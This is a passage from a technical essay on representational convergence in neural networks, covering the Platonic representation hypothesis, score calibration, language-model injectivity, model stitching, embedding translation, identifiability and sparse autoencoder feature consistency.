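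*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) proves a theorem that allows for some of this private information. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, is a network trained to give similar vectors to two related inputs, with a second requirement that stops it from giving every input the same vector. Suppose each photograph or caption determines the state of the world, but also has private details such as the camera angle or the choice of words. Each JEPA learns from pairs of photographs or pairs of captions that show related states but have independent private details. If the pairs of states are the same for both JEPAs, and the best solution is unique up to rotation, then their representations leave out the private details and agree up to rotation.

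The proof is short because the image JEPA and the text JEPA minimize the same quantity once each training problem is rewritten in terms of states of the world. A further theorem limits how much the two networks can differ when they are trained on different pairs.

This setup has the same structure as the card game, with the state of the world in place of the colour and the private details in place of the suit. Every observation still determines the state, so K, I and C all equal the state's entropy. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that a real caption describes only part of a photograph.

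Their experiments compare text networks that have the same architecture and learn from the same captions. On a set of photographs with five captions each, a JEPA trained on different captions of the same photograph had a neighbour score of 0.062 with an image network. A JEPA trained on two altered copies of one caption scored 0.047, and a network trained to predict the next word scored 0.042. The chance score was 0.010. On Huh and colleagues' own test, which used the vision model DINOv2, a JEPA with 109 million parameters scored 0.184, while the language model Qwen2.5-72B, with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.154.

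So the choice of training pairs can matter more than size, which did not follow from the three original reasons. But an image-captioning model wrote most of the JEPA's training texts, so the JEPA learned language from descriptions of what was visible, which complicates the comparison with Qwen. One of the JEPA's four training runs also reached only 0.121, though the average was still 0.168.

### A proof for linear networks

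In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) studied a different kind of network, in which every layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Such a network can compute only linear functions, but researchers often use it as a model of how deeper networks learn. Two networks, A and B, see the same data through different invertible linear transformations, which represent different kinds of input. Both learn the same target, a linear function of the original data plus noise. Each has arbitrary fixed layers before and after the trained layers.

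Under certain conditions, every trained layer of A has the same representation as every trained layer of B, up to rotation and scale. The layers must be wide enough to represent the target, the noise must be independent of the input, and training must reach the best possible solution of a modified problem. The modification is a penalty on large gradients, which approximates the effect of finite step size in stochastic gradient descent. This is the usual training method, and it updates the parameters in small steps on random samples of data.

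The proof has four steps.

1. All networks that fit the target as well as possible compute the same overall function. They can differ only in how they divide the work between layers.
2. One can multiply the output of a layer by any invertible matrix and have the next layer undo it. The network's final output stays the same, but its internal representation is stretched. Most of the best-fitting solutions of A and B therefore do not match.
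3. Stretching a representation also changes the gradients. It makes them smaller in one layer and larger in the next, and their total is smallest when the two layers are in balance. The penalty therefore selects the balanced solutions.
4. At a best-fitting solution, the only remaining prediction error is noise that is independent of the input. With suitably rescaled weights, the balance condition then no longer depends on the fixed layers or on how the network sees the data. A and B satisfy the same equations, so they arrive at the same representation.

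This mechanism is not one of the three that Huh and colleagues proposed. All the solutions compute the same function, so neither capacity nor the number of tasks distinguishes between them.

Ziyin and Chuang describe six ways the match can break. Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, breaks it. Training in infinitely small steps also breaks it, because the hidden layers keep traces of their starting values. The match also fails if A and B learn from differently transformed targets, if training stops at an inferior solution, or if one network's data contain features that the other's lack. Finally, the matching solution can be so sensitive to small parameter changes that training with finite steps never reaches it.

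Weight decay is a difficult case for the original hypothesis because Huh and colleagues mention it as a possible source of the simplicity that should make networks represent data more similarly. Suppose A and B each have two layers and learn to output the same pair of numbers. A receives the pair unchanged, while B receives it with the first number multiplied by four. With weight decay, A's hidden layer contains the original numbers, but B's contains the first one doubled. Distances in the two layers no longer match, although halving the first number in B's hidden layer recovers A's.

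More generally, if a linear network fits its target as well as possible, the noise-free target can be computed from any of its layers by applying the layers that follow. The noise-free target is therefore a common function of A and B whether or not their representations match. As in the idealized world of events, the two networks already share a function, and the proof explains when they also share a geometry.

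For other kinds of model, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can both come arbitrarily close to the best possible fit and still have dissimilar representations. Whether close predictions guarantee similar representations depends on how one measures closeness and similarity. This resembles the earlier problem with natural latents, where two reasoners who each gave the other's theory a tiny probability could end up with very different concepts.

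### Larger collections

The score of 0.16 came from a collection of only 1,024 pairs. In a small collection, two networks may match an item to the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. For a photograph of a car, that neighbour might be the only other car. In a larger collection, the image network might match the photograph to a car in the same pose, while the text network matches its caption to one about the same model of car.

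Koepke, Zverev and colleagues tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) by enlarging the collection to 15 million pairs. For DINOv2 and a language model with 3 billion parameters, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. The agreement is still thousands of times above chance, but more than 99 per cent of the neighbours differ. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so collection size alone does not explain the drop.

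When they kept k at 1 per cent of the collection as it grew, the score stayed roughly constant. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so the original score measures something like the agreement about animals and vehicles in the table above, where k = 2 gave a perfect score and k = 1 did not.

Koepke and colleagues also tested data with 12 generated images for each text prompt, or 11 generated captions for each photograph. In such data, an image's closest neighbour is often another image of the same prompt, while the prompt's closest neighbour is a different prompt. Even though they counted any retrieved item from the right source as a match, the score fell as they added images or captions. A version of the score that groups items from the same source and varies the number of neighbours with the local density remained stable.

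This decline is mostly an artifact of the score. Drawing more images for each prompt lowers the score but does not change the joint distribution of images and prompts, so K, I and C stay the same.

More detailed captions narrow the gap between image and text networks but do not close it, which suggests that missing information is not the only cause. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs with the help of the language model Gemini. They measured agreement by comparing how the networks ranked the distances between all pairs of items. Agreement between image and text networks rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, and it reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the level between two vision models. They conclude that both kinds of network represent fine detail consistently but organize it differently.

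### Whether better models agree more

Huh and colleagues expected agreement to keep increasing as language models improved. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not follow the old trend. Extending the old trend line predicted their scores less accurately than using their average score for every model.

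The quality of the captions may explain part of this. The Wikipedia captions are short and often contain little information about the image. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 language models on several collections. The correlation between a model's score on a general knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed human-written captions. It was 0.59 after a language model shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so clear content seems to matter more than length. Performance on mathematical problems did not correlate significantly with agreement.

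With better captions, scores between image and text networks exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for networks trained on the same kind of data. But these tests again used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours. They show that better language models match vision models more closely on broad similarities, but they do not affect Koepke and colleagues' result about fine detail.

### Scores that rise by chance

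Larger networks can also get higher scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two such effects. Measures that compare the whole table of similarities between items give higher chance scores when the vectors have more dimensions. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so their best match is higher even if all the matches are accidental.

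They correct for this by shuffling the captions, so that each photograph has the wrong one, and repeating the comparison many times. The score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled comparisons exceed becomes the new zero. If that threshold is 0.10 and the real score is 0.28, the calibrated score is (0.28 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.20.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a widely used measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for the neighbour score. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them.

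*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes two differences. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while the other measures are global and depend on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances. It connects all the items of each network into a tree with the smallest total length and counts the links that the two trees share. In the table of animals and vehicles, both trees run through cat, dog, horse, bus, lorry and tram in that order, so they share every link, even though the lengths differ between the networks. The link between cat and dog, for example, has length 1 in the image network and 3 in the text network.

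Across the same kind of model pairs, the tree measure rose with model size, as the neighbour score did. When You and colleagues gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed, agreement dropped at both scales. At a strict setting, where a difference of 1 per cent reduces a link's weight to 0.37, only 5.8 per cent of the neighbour agreement and 5.5 per cent of the tree agreement remained. Some of this drop follows from the weighting itself, but the increase with model size also flattened out, which is more telling. Larger models agree more about which items belong together, but it is much less clear that they agree more about how far apart those items are.

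### What agreement between neighbours implies

A calibrated score above zero is evidence that X and Y are dependent, and so that I(X;Y) is positive, because shuffling the captions removes exactly that dependence. The score does not show what the dependence is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that measures based on correlation cannot determine which of several possible causes a representation stands for. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that the vectors align, but finds it unclear what it would mean for them to converge on an underlying reality. The probability distribution of events in the world is not a representation, so a representation cannot become more like it.

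The score also gives no bound on the error of a common function, because it can be at chance even when the two networks share everything they could share. In Balestriero and LeCun's experiment, the text network scored 0.010 before training, exactly chance, and 0.062 afterwards. If the untrained network already gave every caption a different vector, those vectors contained all the information in the captions, so training rearranged that information but could not add to what the captions had in common with the photographs.

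A high score does not guarantee a good mediator either. Suppose X and Y are jointly Gaussian numbers with correlation ρ. In a fixed collection of 1,024 pairs, the neighbour score approaches 1 as ρ does, because the noise becomes small compared with the gaps between items. But the total error of the best exact mediator then approaches 1 bit, the cliff described earlier for Gaussian data. If X and Y each consist of 100 independent such numbers, the error approaches 100 bits. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions capture most of the agreement between image and text networks, so this number is realistic. The mutual information grows even faster than the error, so the error becomes a small fraction of it, but neither quantity can be determined from the score.

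An average score of 0.16 could mean that the two networks share all ten neighbours for 16 per cent of the items and none for the rest, or that they share one or two neighbours for every item. Only in the first case could one pick out a set of items that both networks organize alike.

Computing K, I and C from the 1,024 pairs themselves does not avoid the problem. If every photograph and every caption has its own vector, a look-up table can match them perfectly, so all three measures are 10 bits for this collection, whatever the networks have learned. To find out whether a common function works on new pairs, one has to choose a variable V and test it on pairs that were not used to choose it.

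For example, V could be the ImageNet class of a photograph. If a classifier trained on the image network's vectors predicts the class correctly 99 per cent of the time, Fano's inequality limits H(V|X) to 0.18 bits, and the same test on the text network limits H(V|Y). This would show that the class is nearly a common function, but not that it explains the dependence. Koepke and colleagues found that, even within a single class, items that are close together in an image network also tend, to some extent, to be close together in a text network. X and Y therefore remain dependent once the class is known, so I(X;Y|V) is above zero. Its size in bits is unknown, because a correlation between two rankings of distances does not determine it.

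## Translating one model's representation into another's

Two networks that read the same text receive the same information. If one instead reads a photograph and the other reads its caption, they can share only part of their information, because the photograph and the caption contain different information. Let T be a text chosen at random, and let two networks that read T compute the representations X = f(T) and Y = g(T). Suppose neither network gives two different texts the same vector, so f and g are both one-to-one.

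1. X determines the text, because only one text produces that vector. So T = f⁻¹(X), and for the same reason T = g⁻¹(Y).
2. X therefore determines Y, since Y = g(f⁻¹(X)), and Y determines X.
3. Any property h(T) of the text, such as its language or its number of commas, equals both h(f⁻¹(X)) and h(g⁻¹(Y)). Either representation is enough to compute it.

The whole text is then a common function, so K = H(T). Since K ≤ I ≤ C ≤ H(X) and H(X) = H(T), K, I and C are all equal, and the text is an exact deterministic natural latent.

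### Language models rarely merge two texts

Real networks are not obviously one-to-one, because many of their components lose information when applied to arbitrary vectors. Normalization, for example, gives almost the same output for a vector and its double. But a language model receives only sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the number of possible sequences up to any given length is finite.

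Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this is enough. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for models that predict the next token. If such a model's initial parameters are random, then with probability 1 no two texts produce the same vector at their last token, and this stays true after any finite number of training steps. The proof treats the parameters as the variable.

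1. Fix two different texts. The squared distance between their vectors is a function of the parameters. The model consists of smooth operations such as multiplication and exponentials, so this function is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point.
2. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, like a curve in a plane.
3. This one is not zero everywhere, because some parameters separate the two texts. For example, an attention head can copy the first token that differs to the last position.
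4. There are finitely many pairs of texts, so the parameters that merge any pair also form a set without volume. Random initial parameters miss it with probability 1.
5. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of parameter space, but it cannot flatten a region with volume onto a set without any. The trained parameters therefore miss the set too.

Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of texts in each of six models and found no pair with the same vector. They then recovered texts from GPT-2 Small by trying tokens at each position until the vector matched. This reproduced all 100 test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. The method needs the vectors at every position, and they leave for future work an efficient method that uses only the last vector.

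The theorem assumes infinitely precise numbers. GPT-2 Small's last vector has 768 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2^12,288 values. There are about 2^16,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so some of them must share a vector. Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, and such collisions seem to be rare between real texts. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen models with rounded activations and found no collisions among the sampled prompts at 8 bits, and a small number at 4 bits.

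Like K, the one-to-one property depends only on exact coincidences. In the first layer of one Llama model, Nikolaou and colleagues found two texts whose vectors were only 0.001 apart. The vectors count as different, but a little noise could make them impossible to tell apart. Von Strauss found that as texts get longer, the hardest pairs to separate get closer together relative to the number of tokens that differ.

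### Information that a limited observer can use

A deterministic translation between two language models therefore almost always exists, but its existence isn't evidence of what they have learned. The theorem also covers untrained models, and the translation g(f⁻¹(X)) just recovers the text and runs the other model on it. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) distinguishes models that are one-to-one on real inputs from models whose inverse can be found in practice. A comparison of what two models have learned should look at how simple the translation is, rather than whether one exists.

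Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a set F of predictors that an observer is able to use. The remaining uncertainty about a variable U is the lowest average surprise that any of them achieves:

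H_F(U|X) = inf E[log₂ 1/q(U|X)], over all q in F.

The usable information is I_F(X→U) = H_F(U) − H_F(U|X), where H_F(U) is H_F(U|X) computed using only predictors that ignore X. If F contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. For linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, it is proportional to the variance that a linear regression explains.

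Suppose a text has two independent properties, s and r, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. s records whether the text is formal, and r records whether it is a question. Alice's network represents the text as (s, r), and Bob's represents it as (s, r, sr), where sr is the product. Each vector determines the other. Now let F contain only logistic predictors, which compute the odds of an outcome from a weighted sum of the coordinates. Alice's vector then has 1 bit of mutual information with sr but no usable information about it, because s and r are each uncorrelated with their product. Logistic predictors can recover all of Alice's vector from Bob's, but they cannot recover sr from Alice's.

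Computation can increase usable information, as it did when Bob's network computed the product, but it can never increase mutual information. According to Xu and colleagues, this difference makes usable information suitable for machine learning, where networks turn pixels into features that a simple classifier can use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) builds on the idea to compare networks.

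### Connecting the halves of two language models

Model stitching is one way to test for a simple translation. The first half of one network processes the input, a simple map translates the result, and the second half of another network computes the output. If the combination predicts well, the map has preserved what the second network needs.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, translated representations between a small and a large model from each of three families. They used affine maps, which multiply a vector by a matrix and then add a constant vector. They trained one map in each direction to reproduce the other model's vectors, with a penalty if the two maps failed to undo each other. The table gives the average next-token loss in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), where lower is better.

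| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, then small | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

With GPT-2, the second half of the large model can use the small model's vectors about as well as the small model's own second half can. The Gemma pair does much worse, with a loss 0.76 nats above that of the small model alone.

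If the models are one-to-one, these increases in loss come from restricting the translation to affine maps, and perhaps from imperfect training of those maps, not from missing information. The right non-linear translation would give the second half of the large model exactly the vectors it normally gets, so it would predict as well as usual.

The low round-trip losses in the last column are weaker evidence of similarity. Any invertible matrix can map one model's representations into another's space, and its inverse can recover them, even if the models have nothing in common. Chen and colleagues also trained their maps to recover the original representations after a round trip.

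They also transferred individual directions in the vector space. Across eight classification tasks, a linear classifier trained on the smaller Pythia model worked about as well on translated vectors from the larger model as a classifier trained directly on the larger model. Directions that make Gemma answer in a particular language transferred well for some languages and poorly for others. All three pairs consist of models from the same family, so the results do not show whether such simple maps exist between unrelated models.

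### Translation without a dictionary

Fitting a mapping like Chen and colleagues' requires both models' vectors for the same texts. Without such pairs, one can only compare how each model's vectors are arranged, but this can be enough. For example, if two maps show the same cities without names and one map is rotated, a reader can still match the cities by the distances between them, unless the layout is symmetrical.

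*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attempted this with text-embedding models, which turn a passage into one vector so that a search engine can compare passages. Its method, vec2vec, uses a million vectors from each of two models, with different passages for each model. It trains one network to translate vectors while a second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones. Translating a vector into the other model's representation and back must also return the original, and translation must roughly preserve the dot products between vectors.

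Jha and colleagues then translated vectors for new passages and checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates was the right one. They tested 20 directions between five models. Three of the models were versions of an earlier one, BERT, and in the six directions between those three, the closest candidate was right at least 99 per cent of the time even without translation. The other 14 directions are a better test of translation, because without it the closest candidate was almost never right. With vec2vec, it was right between 82 and 100 per cent of the time.

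The accuracy of the translations depends on the kind of text. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on questions and passages from Wikipedia. On medical records, its accuracy in the same 14 directions fell to between 1 and 60 per cent. When one of the two models was CLIP, which had learned partly from images, vec2vec found between 0 and 72 per cent of matches. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

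*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaces the translating network with a single matrix, kept close to a rotation. The method divides each model's vectors into 20 clusters, then matches clusters across the models by comparing how similar the clusters within each model are to one another. It repeats this 30 times and uses the matched clusters as reference points to pair vectors that are probably similar. It then fits a rotation to these rough pairs and improves it over many rounds. With 60,000 texts, it found between 96 and 100 per cent of matches in all 20 translation directions. This took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec needs days on a graphics processor.

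A rotation is a very simple translation, and the argument from one-to-one functions gives no reason to expect one. But finding the right passage is easier than reproducing its vector. Picking out one of 8,192 passages takes only 13 bits, whereas a 64-token passage contains about 280 bits, as estimated from GPT-2 Small's loss on web text.

Dar also reports the average cosine similarity between translated and true vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After subtracting each model's average vector, it was between 0.49 and 0.71. Unrelated vectors with this many dimensions would typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the translation is close enough to identify the matching passage. But even with the best scaling, a translation with a similarity of 0.49 accounts for only 24 per cent of the squared length of the true vectors, and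 one with 0.71 accounts for 50 per cent. A linear map less restricted than a rotation might do better.

### When equal predictions imply a linear translation

If two models in one large family make the same predictions, a linear translation between their representations must exist. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that have a vector f(x) for each input x and a vector g(y) for each possible output y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Many image classifiers work this way, as do language models such as GPT-2. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token.

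Suppose two such models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), give every output the same probability for every input, and their vectors have M dimensions.

1. In the ratio of two outputs' probabilities, the normalizing constant cancels, so log(p(a|x)/p(b|x)) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).
2. The two models agree on this ratio, so (g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x).
3. Choose M pairs of outputs, and make their difference vectors the columns of two matrices, L and L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every input.
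4. If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x). One fixed matrix translates every input's vector.

The matrices can be invertible only if there are more outputs than dimensions and the output vectors point in enough different directions. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. A language model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions has plenty of outputs. The two networks can have different architectures, but their vectors must have the same number of dimensions. The theorem covers only the last representation before the output, not the middle layers that Chen and colleagues stitched together.

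Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem also assumes that the two models make identical predictions, but it does not limit how complicated the translation can be, whereas here the form of the model does.

The representations of separately trained models never match exactly. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) therefore defines identifiability up to a tolerance, and in its experiments, existing pretrained models come close to meeting that definition.

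### Four labels around a circle

A small Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee that their representations are similar. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* gives a counterexample, simplified here to four labels and two dimensions. In each model, the label vectors have length ρ and point in four directions 90 degrees apart. Each picture's vector has length 1 and points in the same direction as its label's vector.

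| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | car | truck | ship | horse |
| **Model B** | car | ship | truck | horse |

If ρ is large, each model gives the correct label by far the highest probability. At ρ = 10, each model is wrong about once in 11,000 pictures, and the divergence between their predictions is 0.0007 bits. This divergence tends to zero as ρ grows.

But no linear map turns A's vectors into B's. A linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors. Cars are opposite ships in A but opposite trucks in B, so a linear map that sends cars to cars would send ships to trucks. The best linear map explains only half of the variance, however large ρ is.

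This also affects which concepts a simple classifier can detect. In A, a straight line separates road vehicles (cars and trucks) from ships and horses. In B, cars are diagonally opposite trucks, and ships are diagonally opposite horses, as with the product sr, so a logistic predictor extracts no usable information about whether a picture shows a road vehicle. Yet "road vehicle" is a deterministic function of each representation.

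The same paper reports a similar result in trained networks. Two image classifiers with two-dimensional representations had almost the same test loss, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. However, their predictions were not nearly the same, with a divergence of more than 1 nat.

### Distances that restore the guarantee

The divergence barely reflects the difference between A and B because it gives little weight to rare outcomes. Shown a car at ρ = 10, A gives "truck" a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and B gives it about 1 in 485 million. Both probabilities are too small to matter much for prediction, but the difference between them is large once we take logarithms to get from probabilities to representations.

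The 2025 paper therefore defines a distance based on log-probabilities. It rescales each label's log-probabilities by how much they vary across inputs relative to a reference label, then measures how much the difference between the two models still varies. It does the same across labels for each input and takes the largest result. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, measured from 0 to 1 after a suitable linear change of coordinates, is at most 2Mε. In a simulated version of the counterexample, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the label vectors grew, but the new distance stayed at about 1.32.

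This guarantee is weak in high dimensions. With M = 1,000, it is informative only if ε is below 0.0005. In experiments on small artificial problems, wider networks had smaller distances and more similar representations, even where the bound was too loose to explain this pattern.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance. A logit is the dot product f(x)·g(y) before the model converts it into a probability. With the label vectors centred on zero, the squared distance d² is the average squared difference between the two models' logits, summed over labels. They prove that

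average canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ),

where the left-hand side is 1 if the representations are linear transformations of each other, and μ is the variance of the logits in the weakest of the M directions they span. For A and B at ρ = 10, d is 14.

A small divergence does limit d if no probability is ever below some τ, but only very loosely:

d² ≤ (4(ln τ)²/τ) × divergence.

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million. To guarantee that d is below 1, the divergence would have to be below about 0.00000004 nats.

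In distillation, a small "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". The usual method minimizes the divergence between their predictions. Nielsen and colleagues compared it with matching the logits. On an artificial data set, all the students classified 99.9 per cent of inputs correctly, but the average canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 for the usual method and 0.999 for logit matching.

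They also trained teachers on pictures of birds to represent both the species and an attribute such as the colour of the crest. Students trained in the usual way identified the species well, but a linear classifier could read the attribute from their vectors only slightly more often than the 3 per cent expected by chance. With one form of logit matching, the classifier's accuracy came within 17 percentage points of the teacher's. The usual students may still have retained the attribute. If a student's map from pictures to vectors is one-to-one, the crest colour is still a deterministic function of the vector, even though a linear classifier can't compute it.

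## Features learned twice by sparse autoencoders

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to find single concepts in a network without choosing them beforehand. A linear classifier can test whether a representation makes one chosen concept, such as the colour of a bird's crest, easy to read, but it can't list the concepts that the network uses. Individual neurons don't help much either, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

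A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero, and its decoder uses z to build an approximation ĥ of the original vector:

z = σ(Eh + b), ĥ = Dz + c.

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and σ sets most entries to zero. Each column of D is a direction in the activation space, and the matching entry of z gives its strength. A direction and its strength together make up a "feature". The dictionary is the full set of features, perhaps 16,384 of them, with 64 active for any one token. If these are the concepts the network uses, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find them again.

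### Two dictionaries for one language model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language model, using the same text in the same order, and changed only the random seed for the initial weights. Because features have no fixed order, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each feature in one autoencoder with a different feature in the other, so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. They paired the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately. A feature counts as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

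By this rule, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for one layer of Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the figure was 30 per cent. With nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of each one's features still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature it was paired with responded to fragments of longer words. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but not a complete list of the model's features.

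The autoencoders in these experiments are trained on the same network with different random seeds, so a low overlap between their dictionaries is not evidence that two networks have different concepts.

### Higher scores from other measures

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a consistency of 0.80 for Pythia 160M, which is the average cosine of the matched pairs, not the share of pairs above a threshold. If 60 per cent of pairs had a cosine of 0.97 and the rest had 0.55, the average would be 0.80, but only 60 per cent would count as shared. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half as large, and for each type of autoencoder they kept the settings that gave the most consistent features. The average cosine was 0.96 for the most frequently active features and 0.51 for the rarest. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports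 both an average cosine and Paulo and Belrose's stricter count, which makes such results easier to compare.

The two groups also disagree about which autoencoders are more consistent. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest entries of z, while the older ReLU type penalizes the sum of the entries. Song and colleagues rank TopK among the most consistent, but Paulo and Belrose found more overlap among ReLU autoencoders than among TopK ones.

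Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also found ReLU autoencoders more stable than TopK ones. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared in other runs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of TopK features reappeared almost every time, and 10 per cent almost never did. For ReLU autoencoders with a similar number of active features, the figures were 81 and 0.3 per cent. However, the ReLU autoencoders explained only 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for TopK. These results may differ from those of Song and colleagues partly because Song's ReLU dictionaries contained many rarely active features, which matched badly and lowered the average.

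Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random parameters. Stable features mostly disappeared, although automatic descriptions of the features could still look convincing. Stability therefore partly reflects what the language model has learned, unlike K, which is just as high for untrained models.

Sparse autoencoders can reconstruct activations similarly well without learning the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, one type of autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2 per cent of its features met Paulo and Belrose's criterion. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability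 research, recommends treating a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

### Eight combinations of three properties

A feature without a counterpart may still be easy to compute from the other dictionary. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* gives the example of two camera systems at a road junction. When one reports "car", the other reports "sedan" or "SUV". Either system's label is enough to identify the object as a light vehicle, even though neither "sedan" nor "SUV" matches "car" one to one.

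The same thing can happen to every feature at once. Suppose each text is in English or French, a question or a statement, and formal or informal, with all eight combinations equally likely. Suppose also that a language model has six perpendicular unit vectors, one for each property, and represents a text by adding the three that apply.

Dictionary A has six features, one for each property, and three are active at a time. Dictionary B has eight features, one for each combination, and one is active at a time. Both reconstruct every activation exactly.

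The direction for "formal French question" in B is the sum of three directions from A, divided by √3 to give it unit length. Its cosine is 1/√3 = 0.58 with each of the three and zero with A's other features. No pair reaches 0.7, so the dictionaries share no features under the matching rule. But the active features in either dictionary determine which of the eight combinations the text has, so K is 3 bits, which is all the information there is.

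The strength of "French" in A is the sum of the strengths of B's four French features, divided by √3. The conversion from A to B is non-linear. If f, r and q are the strengths of "formal", "French" and "question" in A, the strength of "formal French question" in B is √3 × max(0, f + r + q − 2).

Song and colleagues describe a theorem that would rule this out, but it applies only if the data include enough different combinations, and the example has only eight. Under the theorem, two dictionaries must contain the same features up to order and scale if both reconstruct the data exactly with at most k active features and neither can produce the same vector from two different sparse codes. For a dictionary of d features, the theorem uses k × (d choose k)² combinations. With 16,384 features and 64 active at a time, that is about 10³⁶³, so the theorem in this form cannot guarantee consistency for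 a real dictionary.

Real dictionaries show signs of the same ambiguity. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features lie mostly in a lower-dimensional part of the activation space that is nearly the same for every seed. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 true features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, but a feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs, because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) likewise finds that whole groups of features, such as those for emotions or time, correspond well across different language models.

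A common subspace still doesn't prove that one code can be computed from the other. One could test this directly by encoding and decoding an activation with dictionary B, then feeding the result to A's encoder. Any part of A's usual code that this reproduces can be computed from B's code. An exact reconstruction would reproduce all of A's code, but one that captures 89 per cent of the variance would probably lose some of it.

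### What a match leaves uncertain

Matched features are only approximately equal, so the question is how much one leaves uncertain about the other. Suppose two matched features are each active on 1 per cent of tokens, and when one is active, the other is active nine times out of ten. Let U and V record whether each feature is active. Then

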